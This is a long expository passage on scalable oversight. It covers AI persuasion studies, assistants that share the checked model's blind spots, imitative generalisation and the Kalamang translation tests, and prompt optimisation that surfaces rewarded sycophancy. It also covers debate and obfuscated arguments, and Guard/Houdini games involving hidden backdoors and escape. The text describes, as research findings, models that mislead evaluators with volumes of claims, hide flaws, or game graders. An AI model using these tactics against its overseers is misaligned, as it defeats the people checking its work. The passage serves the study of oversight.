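The original paper presented its experiment as a test of ordinary RLHF, but the rerun suggests that a model that can find the right answer may learn to give it rather than bluff. The original result is still a reason to worry about tasks where neither the model nor the evaluator can tell what is true, because training can then reward only convincing arguments.

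The programming result has held up better. The software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

They also accept the general risk, and note that companies have taught deployed systems to mislead people by optimising for users' feedback. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained only on how far they changed someone's beliefs behaved worse in several ways, including making things up, because the reward didn't distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest. The researchers then gave models explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting point and a reward that also took honesty and similar qualities into account, which could make them both better behaved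 and more persuasive.

### Persuasion by volume

AI systems may already be more persuasive than most of the people who would have to judge their arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK how far they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and asked again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

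The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims were persuasive too.

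People were also bad at noticing false claims. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an AI with bad aims could use persuasion on the people who audit it, but their experiments don't show how well that would work on someone whose job is to find errors. Nobody asked the participants to check anything, and a policy question has no gold label.

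The figures are still a reason to keep arguments short. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each of 37 claims. An evaluator given a critique with 37 claims can't check them all in that time, and may be impressed by how many there are. One or two claims with sources would be less impressive but easier to check. Debate might reduce the problem by giving both sides equal space, although the evaluator would then have twice as many claims to check.

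*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing evaluation, because its questions had right answers. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. After each conversation, students learned the correct answer.

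On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Students then adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Students were unsure about the fifth question, so some would have switched anyway, but the researchers estimated that only about 40% would have.

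Arguing for a true answer gave the adviser no clear advantage. On the fifth question, it persuaded students 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% of the time when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be chance. Students' accuracy went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after.

Automation bias can't easily explain these results, because the instructions described GPT-4.5 only as "an advisor" and warned that it might be wrong. Some students may have guessed that it was an AI, but its arguments probably account for most of the effect.

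Students whose adviser was always wrong did learn from its record, rating it as incorrect much more often than the other groups did. But they were no better at working out why it was wrong, and rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely. Without feedback, people didn't even learn which assistant to trust. Jones and colleagues report that they followed an always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and an always-right one 38% of the time.

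Evaluators of difficult outputs are usually like the people without feedback, because developers would hardly need their judgement if the right answer were quickly available. Developers could mix in some outputs with known answers and tell evaluators whether they judged those correctly. This would teach evaluators how reliable the assistant is on those outputs, but it could make them trust the assistant too much if it is worse on the rest.

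### An assistant with the same blind spots

An assistant can also mislead evaluators without any persuasion, by making the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose the model and the assistant answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets ten wrong. The evaluator accepts an answer if the two agree and investigates if they don't, and so accepts any wrong answer they share.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Eight mistakes in common |
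|---|---|---|
| Questions on which they agree | 82 | 96 |
| Wrong answers among these | 1 (1.2%) | 8 (8.3%) |
| Questions the evaluator investigates | 18 | 4 |
| Model's mistakes among these | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The assistant is equally accurate in both columns, so no one could detect the problem from its accuracy. Agreement would seem reassuring in both cases, and the evaluator with the worse assistant would have less work to do.

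Recchia and colleagues' second study shows how this could happen, because GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the research questions for checking them. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had labelled high priority. A model that doesn't detect its own mistake can't easily direct someone else to it. However, nobody compared these research questions with ones from a different model, so they may have been weak for other reasons.

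Another company's model may not provide an independent check, since different models can learn from much the same text. In the experiment on vaccination conversations, Llama's labels were closer to GPT-4's than to those of unassisted people. A dictionary or a program that runs code is safer because it doesn't depend on what a language model has learned.

Developers can measure the overlap if they have outputs they already know are wrong. If an assistant catches 80% of mistakes in general but only 20% of those made by the model it checks, the evaluator needs to know the second figure.

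## Can a written guide let people judge what no expert knows?

Developers can measure how many errors an assistant misses only if someone knows which outputs are wrong. In *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem* (2020), Paul Christiano imagines a case in which nobody does. A language model has been trained on large amounts of English and Klingon text and writes both languages fluently, but none of the Klingon comes with an English translation, and nobody speaks both languages. Developers want to train the model to translate from Klingon, so someone has to judge its translations. Back-translations and quality-estimation scores can't help, because they require a system that already translates well.

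### Why ratings and debate fail

Christiano doesn't expect a neat English equivalent for every Klingon word. The model could explain that a word names a small animal, perhaps something like a frog, and label that explanation uncertain. But evaluators who see two English explanations of the same Klingon sentence can only tell which one reads better, so RLHF would reward believable explanations whether or not they were right.

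People who study whales face this problem. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) offers theory and early experiments suggesting that people may be able to evaluate a translator from its English output alone if the language is complex enough. Nonsensical output would count against a translator, but wrong translations can also make sense. For example, many sentences would make sense whether the Klingon word "qapla" meant "great success" or "minor success".

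Two AIs could debate the meaning of "qapla", but the evaluator would have little to check. In the headache drug example, one more quotation from the review could settle the matter, whereas each Klingon sentence is only weak evidence of what "qapla" means, so the debaters would have to combine many of them. To interpret each sentence, they would also have to agree on its other words, which may be just as hard as agreeing on "qapla".

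The model may not be able to cite its evidence, just as a Spanish speaker knows what *avergonzada* means but can't list the books and conversations they learned it from.

The same difficulty arises whenever a model relies on intuitions built up from a large amount of data. Christiano's other example is a model with an intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money. For now, developers can often hire someone with the relevant knowledge, because most of what a language model has learned came from people. That will stop working once models learn, by trial and error, things that no person has learned.

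### Rival dictionaries

A commenter on Christiano's post suggested a different kind of debate. Each debater writes a complete English–Klingon dictionary. The evaluator picks a Klingon passage at random and decides which dictionary is more helpful for understanding it, perhaps after hearing the debaters argue. A dictionary that was wrong about many words would eventually do badly. The commenter acknowledged that a debater might still win by manipulating the evaluator.

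Christiano replied that this was basically his own proposal with three differences. Writing a full dictionary for every debate would probably take too much work, so he would develop the explanations while the language model was training. He would also replace the dictionary with a model that answers questions about meaning. A dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows, so a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is still a mediocre translator. Finally, he would count an explanation as helpful if it helped a person predict the next word of the passage.

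The last change matters most. An evaluator can feel that they understand a Klingon passage and be wrong, but the passage itself shows which word comes next. The procedure would run like this:

1. While the language model trains on Klingon, developers train a second model, the helper, to explain what Klingon phrases mean.
2. A person sees part of a Klingon passage, consults the helper and predicts the next word.
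3. Developers adjust the helper so that people's predictions improve.
4. People use the same helper to judge proposed translations, and developers train the translator on those judgements.

This procedure deals with the weak evidence about "qapla" without asking anyone to cite it. Suppose that knowing the right meaning multiplies the probability a person gives to the correct next word by 1.01, from 20% to 20.2%. One passage provides almost no evidence, but over 1,000 such passages the advantage compounds to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000 to 1. People's guesses vary by much more than 1%, so the procedure would need many more than 1,000 passages.

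Another reader of the post noticed a way for the helper to cheat. If a passage lists fruit and the next word is Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could announce that word or claim that the passage is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Either reply leads to a perfect prediction without explaining the passage.

To prevent this, developers have to reward the helper for being plausible as well as useful. For Klingon, Christiano thinks a crude standard might be enough, namely that the helper should mostly just explain what terms mean. For other subjects, people would need a better way to judge how plausible an explanation is before they see how well it works. Statisticians call this kind of judgment a prior, and Christiano calls his general method "learning the prior".

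### Choosing a guide

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, calls it imitative generalisation. Her *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021) explains it using dog photos. Suppose developers have photos labelled by breed and want to label new ones. All the huskies in the labelled photos are on snow, but some in the new photos are on grass. The available evaluators don't know the breeds.

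A neural network trained on the old photos might learn that a photo with a white lower half shows a husky. It would then mislabel the huskies on grass. Someone who had never heard of huskies would still think the word more likely to refer to the dog than to the snow. Barnes wants to use that human judgement to choose a written guide, called *z*, for labelling the new photos.

1. People judge how plausible different guides are. One model learns to predict these judgements, which gives *P*(*z*).
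2. People judge how likely a label *y* is for a photo *x* if they assume that the guide is right. Another model learns to predict these judgements, which gives *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*).
3. A program searches for the guide with the highest score.
4. As the search reaches new kinds of guide, people judge some of them and developers retrain both models.
5. People use the winning guide to label a sample of the new photos. A final model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

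Few people could state these probabilities reliably, so in practice Barnes would ask them which of two guides, or which of two labels, is more likely. The score in step 3 is

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the old photos. The logarithm of a probability is zero if the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. A guide therefore scores well if people find it plausible and if it leads them to the known labels. According to Bayes' rule, the guide with the highest score is the one a person should consider most probable after studying every old photo, provided the labels are independent of one another. No person has to study them all, because the models do that part.

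The method's main safety benefit comes in step 5. The final model only has to label photos of the same kind as the ones people have just labelled, so people, rather than the model, have to generalise from snow to grass.

### When the wrong guide wins

Barnes gives no numbers for the huskies, so the ones here are invented to show how the score works. Suppose people assign a log prior of −5 to a guide that describes a husky as a wolf-like dog, and −12 to a guide that uses snow to identify huskies. With natural logarithms, the difference of 7 means they find the wolf guide about 1,100 times as plausible as the snow guide.

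| Guide | Log prior | Total if both fit the old photos equally (−10) | Total if the fits are −18 and −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a wolf-like dog" | −5 | −15 | −23 |
| "A husky is a dog in a photo with snow" | −12 | −22 | −22 |

If the guides fit the old photos equally well, the wolf guide wins easily. But some of the old photos may be blurred or show other wolf-like breeds on grass, and snow would be the better clue in those. If the snow guide fits the old photos 8 points better, it wins by one point, and people who follow it will mislabel the new photos.

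Collecting more photos of the same kind would make this worse. If the snow guide gained its 8 points over 100 photos, another 100 would give it about 8 more, but it would still lose only 7 for being less plausible. A few photos of huskies on grass would help.

A better guide might also solve the problem. It could state that huskies look like wolves and that whoever took the old photos happened to find the huskies on snow. Suppose people give this guide a log prior of −8 because it makes an extra claim, and it fits as well as the snow guide. Its total is then −18, higher than either of the others. With this guide, people could use snow as a clue in the old photos and ignore it in the new ones. So a guide can sometimes be both sensible and a good fit, but the search has to find it.

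Klingon is a harder case than the huskies because people would test the helper on one task and use it for another. The test is whether it lets them predict the next Klingon word, but they would use it to judge English translations. Suppose the helper swaps "left" and "right" in every explanation. People could predict most passages just as well, and the swapped explanations would be just as plausible. In a human language, a passage about which hand most people write with would reveal the swap, but nobody knows which hand most Klingons use.

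### Can people use such a guide?

Searching for a guide is difficult because text doesn't change smoothly. Developers training a neural network can calculate how a tiny change to each of its numbers would affect the score, but no tiny change turns "wolf" into "fox". Barnes suggests having people write and revise guides, training a model to imitate this process, and using that model to steer the search. The search would then depend on people having roughly the right kind of idea.

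Her biggest worry is that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Describing every dog breed is probably much harder than showing examples. Diagrams would help with dogs, since people are good at interpreting what they see. It is much less clear what would help someone follow instructions about how proteins fold.

Barnes's alternative is a guide that is partly a neural network, with notes on what each part detects. An evaluator could then see that the parts for pointed ears, a fluffy coat and a tail had all responded to a photo, without needing to know how those parts work. But the notes could be wrong. If a note called the snow detector a husky detector, the guide would fit the old photos just as well. An evaluator might catch this by noticing that ears and coats did not affect the supposed husky detector, but only if they understood something about how the network's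 parts connect.

**Guides too long to read.** A full guide to what a model knows about Klingon could be too long for anyone to read. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later analysis of the proposal, compares the guide to Wikipedia, which people can use to answer a question without reading all of it. Barnes and Christiano suggest that an AI could find the relevant part, or two AIs could debate what the guide implies about a case.

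This sort of debate should be easier to judge than the original one about "qapla", because the debaters can quote the guide. It resembles the debates about hidden stories, in which one side can expose a misleading quotation by showing the next sentence. But the evaluator would again depend on an AI to choose what to show, and the guide was partly meant to avoid that dependence.

**Judging a whole guide.** *Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that using a guide may be easier than judging how plausible it is, because a person can label one photo with a small part of the guide, but the guide's log prior, log *P*(*z*), depends on all of it. Suppose a guide makes 10,000 claims and people consider each one 99.9% likely. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are right is about 1 in 22,000, which gives a log prior of about −10. If they all follow from a single theory of Klingon grammar,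 and so are right or wrong together, the chance is 99.9% and the log prior is almost 0.

That difference of 10 is larger than the 7 points that separated the two husky guides. Someone who checks the claims one at a time would give the same answers in both cases. Barnes proposes asking people to compare two versions of a guide. This would help if the versions differed in only a few places, because the parts they share would mostly cancel out, but it would help much less if they were based on different theories.

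None of these replies is a working method. Christiano called his own plan for Klingon a "vague hope", and *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Barnes as saying that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, only impractical ones that would do roughly the right thing. It also says Christiano came to think that the guide would have to reflect the structure of the neural network itself. Another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, thought the guide would probably end up being the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. In that case the evaluator would have to interpret a neural network, and the guide would save little work.

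### Learning Kalamang from a book

Still, people have learned a good deal from written guides to unfamiliar languages. The closest real case to Klingon is Kalamang, a recently documented language of Indonesia that language models had not learned from their training data. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar book and other reference material and tested how well they translated. For comparison, a person who didn't know Kalamang learned from written material and did the same task.

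The scores use chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a correct version, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) gives these results for translation from English into Kalamang:

| Translator | chrF |
|---|---|
| Tanzer and colleagues' model | 45.8 |
| A linguist who learned from written material | 57.0 |
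| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole grammar book | 59.1 |

A written guide can help a person learn much of a language without a teacher. But the linguist was producing translations rather than judging them, and a high chrF score can hide the kind of error an evaluator needs to catch. If the correct Spanish sentence is *Estaba muy avergonzada en la reunión*, the version with *embarazada*, which says the woman was pregnant, scores about 68, higher than any score in the table, because most of its letters are the same.

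The experiment had other weaknesses. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out that each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences and that the linguist may have learned from them during the test. In the later Gemini experiment, a person who wasn't fluent in Kalamang rated both the model's translations and their own.

The most important difference between Kalamang and Klingon is that someone who understood Kalamang wrote the 500-page grammar book and translated its examples. Without people like that, there would have been no correct translations to score against. So the linguist's result shows that a person can learn from an expert's guide, but not whether they could learn from one that no expert had checked.

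Aycock and colleagues found that most of the book's benefit came from its translated examples, at least for models. They split the book into translated examples and grammar explanations, and gave each part to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their measure, chrF++, also accounts for word order, so their scores aren't comparable with the ones above.

| What the model received | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
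|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but Gemini translated almost as well with them alone as with the whole book. It scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book when translating into Kalamang, which the researchers attribute to the extra Kalamang words in the explanations. A small translation model trained only on the examples scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book.

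This is a problem for the Klingon helper, because nobody could supply translated examples. The model could write its own, but an evaluator could check them only by predicting Klingon text. The explanations alone doubled the model's score, though they also contain some Kalamang words.

Other studies of models had mostly similar results. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Manchu, reports that extracts from grammar books hardly helped. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025), a model did learn from a grammar of an invented language, but the benefit faded quickly as the language became more complex. With the grammar, its accuracy in translating into English was at least 97% on the first set of sentences and at most 26% on the last three sets.

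People may be better than models at using explanations. Aycock and colleagues cite evidence that people solve problems like translation more efficiently when they study worked examples with explanations. The Kalamang book is also a description for linguists, not a course for learners. Even models made better use of grammar when they judged sentences instead of translating them. Gemini was best at telling a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one when it had both the translated examples and a long list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English.

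Models may also get better at using reference material. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes training them to do so. But this would improve the AI's translations without helping a person judge them.

### Readable prompts

A more recent experiment searched for written instructions that make a model perform better. Caleb Biddulph and colleagues, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), wanted to find out what a model learns when its training rewards bad behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning stores the lesson in the model's weights, where people can't easily read it. The researchers used a method called GEPA, which stores the lesson in the model's written instructions, or prompt:

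1. A model follows a prompt on many examples, and a program scores its answers.
2. A second model reads the examples, answers and scores, and proposes a better prompt.
3. The process repeats, and the best prompts survive.

In one test, the researchers rewarded the model for agreeing with users' delusions, but only if those users had a history of trusting AI uncritically. GEPA's prompt explicitly told the model to reject the suspicions of users who consulted doctors or lawyers and confirm those of users who relied on "blind trust". Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned this distinction in their written reasoning.

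The instruction about trusting users is like the instruction to look for snow in the husky guide. It earns a high score on the training examples, but a reader can see that something is wrong with it. Biddulph and colleagues had an AI delete such instructions from the prompts. The model then generally earned less of the flawed reward and did better by the standard the researchers cared about.

Deleting the obvious instruction wasn't always enough. In another test, questions came with hints that pointed to wrong answers. After the AI removed the main instruction to follow the hints, one prompt still described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model copy answers from fake grading scripts more often. A person might easily approve that description, so anyone who has to judge a long guide from its parts could miss a harmful one.

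The experiment bears on two of the objections to imitative generalisation. A program can search for useful text by having a language model propose sensible revisions, instead of making tiny changes to words. But in two of the three tests, no prompt earned as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning, and the researchers think some strategies may be hard to put into words.

GEPA's results are weaker evidence about whether a guide can teach people. The prompts were for a language model that already knew a great deal, so they only had to state what the model wouldn't have done anyway. "Translate this accurately" might be an excellent prompt for a model that already knows Klingon, but it would teach a person no Klingon. GEPA also had no equivalent of log *P*(*z*). It chose prompts by their reward alone, and the check for bad instructions came afterwards.

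One commenter on Biddulph and colleagues' post saw big similarities to imitative generalisation, but knew of no experiment that had tested that idea itself. Researchers could test it by training a model on separate collections of English and Spanish text, with no translations between them, and having it write a guide to Spanish. English speakers who knew no Spanish could then use the guide to judge translations. Bilingual translators could check how often the English speakers chose *embarazada*, which means "pregnant", as the translation of "embarrassed".

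## Can assisted evaluators oversee models more capable than they are?

English speakers could test an AI's guide to Spanish because bilingual translators could check the result. If a model surpasses every expert, nobody will be able to do that check. Many researchers hope AI assistance can replace the experts, because it should improve along with the models people have to judge.

### The recursive argument

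The hope depends on a cycle:

1. With help from today's AI, people judge its outputs better than they could alone.
2. Developers use these better judgements to train a better AI.
3. The better AI gives people better help.
4. People can then judge the better AI's outputs, and the cycle repeats.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate research at Anthropic, describes an ideal result in which every answer people rely on ultimately rests on something a person fully understands. People would then use the AI as a tool without deferring much to it.

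There is good evidence that critiques, back-translations and conversations with a chatbot help people make better judgements than they do alone. But assisted people often do worse than the AI does on its own, and in those cases their judgements contain more mistakes than the answers they are supposed to correct.

The second step requires that training reward what evaluators care about, not just what they can see. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the story experiment, the AI learned to answer correctly when it and the reward model could read whole stories, but learned little when they couldn't.

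The third step requires a more capable AI to inform evaluators, not just persuade them. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, larger models wrote better critiques but also detected more flaws that they didn't explain. A critic must also be better than the evaluator at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, or it has little to add.

For the cycle to continue, assistance has to improve at least as fast as the outputs become harder to judge. In Saunders and colleagues' test, critiques raised the share of planted flaws that people found from 27% to 45%, a factor of 1.7. If unassisted people found only 13.5% of the next model's flaws, half the earlier share, critiques would have to raise that by a factor of 3.3 to keep the assisted share at 45%.

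### Ten people and a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues tested the first step with ten people hired through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions for students and professionals, and five answered questions about long stories they had only five minutes to read. Each person answered 100 four-choice questions with help from an Anthropic chatbot, then a different 100 without it.

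| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, on average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, by vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Chatbot, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot, on average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the chatbot, by vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

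Confident people's votes counted for more. The best method for the chatbot was to have it reason through each question 20 times and use the reasoning that a reward model scored highest.

People developed sensible ways to question the chatbot. They asked it for quotations they could find in the story, or restarted the conversation and asked about each possible answer separately. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

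The results come from eight of the ten people. In each group, one person working alone had beaten the chatbot's best score, scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. The researchers excluded both because a sandwiching test needs people who know less than the model. The exclusion makes sense, but it also removed the people the chatbot was least likely to help.

Even after this, the exam questions were a weak test of supervising a more capable model, because the remaining four people could match the chatbot's best score by voting. The timed stories were a better test, but the people in that test lacked time rather than ability.

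The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could find out which tactics worked. Supervisors of a model that surpasses all experts would have no such feedback. They would have to decide for themselves when to trust their judgement, and the participants were not very good at this. The assisted group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

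### Knowing and deferring

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed these conversations. On the exam questions, people sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. A second dataset from the same researchers showed a larger difference, 3.6 compared with 5.8. If careful questioning had produced the gains, we might expect longer conversations to go with better answers.

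Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. A rough calculation shows how far this could go. If people either know an answer or guess among four choices, they must know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone. Suppose they copy the chatbot on the other 57%, and it gets 57.2% of those right. Their score would be

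43% + 57% × 57.2% = 75.6%.

The actual figure was 75.4%, so people could have achieved the whole improvement without catching any of the chatbot's mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

The same calculation for the timed stories gives 72.0%, less than the 76.8% that people scored, so they probably also gained something from the conversations, perhaps by checking quotations. This fits the reanalysis, which found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on the stories.

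The evidence about message counts is inconclusive. Hard questions lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the same pattern could appear even if questioning the chatbot helped. Recchia and colleagues also present the analysis as exploratory.

If they are right, however, the advantage will shrink as models improve. In the calculation, people beat the chatbot by correcting it on questions that it gets wrong and they can answer, which adds 43% × 42.8%, or about 18 points. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the same knowledge would add about two points. On questions that nobody in the group can answer, people would add nothing. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, which came close to that case, people scored below the chatbot.

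### Arguments with a hidden flaw

If people can't supply the missing knowledge, they can ask AIs to break a hard question into easier ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces what the function does, and the second disputes a step that uses a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which the evaluator can check without understanding the rest of the program.

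*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a person would judge many such debates during training, and the AIs would be rewarded based on those judgments. But this works only if the honest AI can find the point to dispute. A dishonest AI can split a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into it in 2020, when they had people debate physics questions.

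A number with 2,000 digits gives a simple example. Suppose it is the product of two large primes, but a dishonest debater says that it is prime and supports this with two claims about some smaller number *X*:

- The 2,000-digit number has no prime factor below *X*.
- It has no prime factor between *X* and its own square root.

If both claims were true, the number would be prime. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater knows that one of the claims is false. The honest debater can't tell which one without finding a factor, which is practically impossible, and so can only guess. The dishonest debater can then split the disputed claim in the same way. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

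In this example, the honest debater could win by explaining the quick test. The physics debates were more troubling because the honest arguments also had many steps, any of which could be wrong. If a false argument has 100 steps and only one is wrong, an evaluator who checks five at random will find no error 95% of the time, so this check will rarely distinguish it from a true argument.

One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check. In the programming example, the first AI would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible because a version of the argument that people can follow may be far too long to write, even if an AI can reach the answer in a short computation.

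### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to stop requiring the honest side to find the flaw:

1. One AI, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Another AI, Bob, estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of Bob's estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

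In the example of the 2,000-digit number, Bob knows that exactly one of Alice's two claims is false. If he has no reason to suspect one more than the other, he gives each a probability of 50%. Alice then has to say which estimate is too low, but she doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can only guess, and on average she gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

An honest Alice who splits a problem in a suitable way can always win. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using about as much computation as she does. Both results are mathematical theorems rather than experiments with trained models or human judges, so much depends on their assumptions.

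**Bob must be about as capable as Alice.** The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. If Alice had multiplied the two primes herself and Bob knew nothing about them, she would know which of his estimates was wrong. Developers would therefore need two AIs with similar abilities and knowledge.

**Honest arguments must be stable**, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must be correct. The argument has a 90% chance of being sound if each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, but only a 37% chance if each step has a 99% chance. Few people can reliably tell 99% from 99.9%, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues think evaluators should be suspicious of such arguments anyway.

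An argument that relies on many independent pieces of evidence can be much more stable. If a program passes many different tests, for example, doubts about one of them matter little. When Alice can't find a stable argument, the procedure rejects her claim even if it is true. This protects evaluators from false arguments, but it could make the procedure useless for subjects in which most true arguments are long chains, and nobody yet knows how many subjects are like that.

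**People must get the small questions right.** The proof assumes that people correctly answer the questions at the end of a debate. Its guarantee would not hold if an evaluator were certain that *embarazada* means "embarrassed" rather than "pregnant", however well the AIs had divided up the translation.

An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the error.

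### Chains of overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. To measure a single step, they had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tried to supervise a "Houdini" that tried to escape or deceive it.

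They gave each model Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Two equal players each have a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower than Houdini has a 9% chance. Each model had separate ratings as Guard and Houdini in each game. The researchers plotted these against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, rise steadily, then level off once it played perfectly.

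A chain succeeds only if every step does, so the researchers multiplied the success rates of the steps. If overseeing a much stronger model in one step worked 50% of the time, but two smaller steps each worked 80% of the time, the two-step chain would work 64% of the time. They calculated the best number of steps for each game and estimated how often the chain would work if the final model's general rating was 400 points above the first Guard's.

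| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malfunction planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random in debate would be right 50% of the time. In the single-step games, more capable judges did better, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. This is encouraging for a chain of models in which each judge is more capable than the last. Human evaluators don't improve in this way, so any gains would have to come from better assistance.

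These percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. None of the overseers were people, and the researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave. A model that deceived its overseers on its own initiative might behave quite differently. The researchers also assumed that the steps were independent and that the trends in their data would continue. If the first overseer misses a flaw that the next model inherits, later failures become more likely, and multiplying the success rates would overestimate the chance that every step succeeds.

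Comparing trends is more useful. In Backdoor Code, greater general ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards. The stronger Houdinis wrote more backdoors that worked, but their backdoors were no harder to detect. An overseer who looked only at the win rate could easily conclude that stronger Houdinis were better at hiding backdoors.

### Making solutions easier to check

Developers could also train models to write outputs that evaluators can judge with less assistance. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tried this with grade-school maths. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to judge them. The prover sometimes plays a helpful role and sometimes a "sneaky" one, in which it tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier will accept. This training is meant to make the helpful prover's reasoning easier for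 people and smaller models to check.

The researchers report a trade-off between getting the most answers right and writing solutions that are easy to judge. They consider their results promising for trusting models that surpass people. But they used the known answers to grade-school maths problems to determine which solutions should convince the verifier. They hope later versions will need few or no known answers.

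People would still have to read the finished solutions, and someone would have to make sure readers could understand the real reasoning, because a solution can become easier to follow by leaving out the difficult part.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that counting correct verdicts doesn't fully test whether assisted evaluators can oversee more capable models, because an evaluator can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a proof contains a sign error on line 12, but an evaluator rejects it because line 3 looks strange. The verdict is right, but the same habit will lead to mistakes on proofs where the strange-looking line is correct. The researchers therefore built datasets in which experts marked where the error is or described it. These datasets can be used to test whether an evaluator found the real flaw, but experts still have to find it first.

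### Strong students with weak teachers

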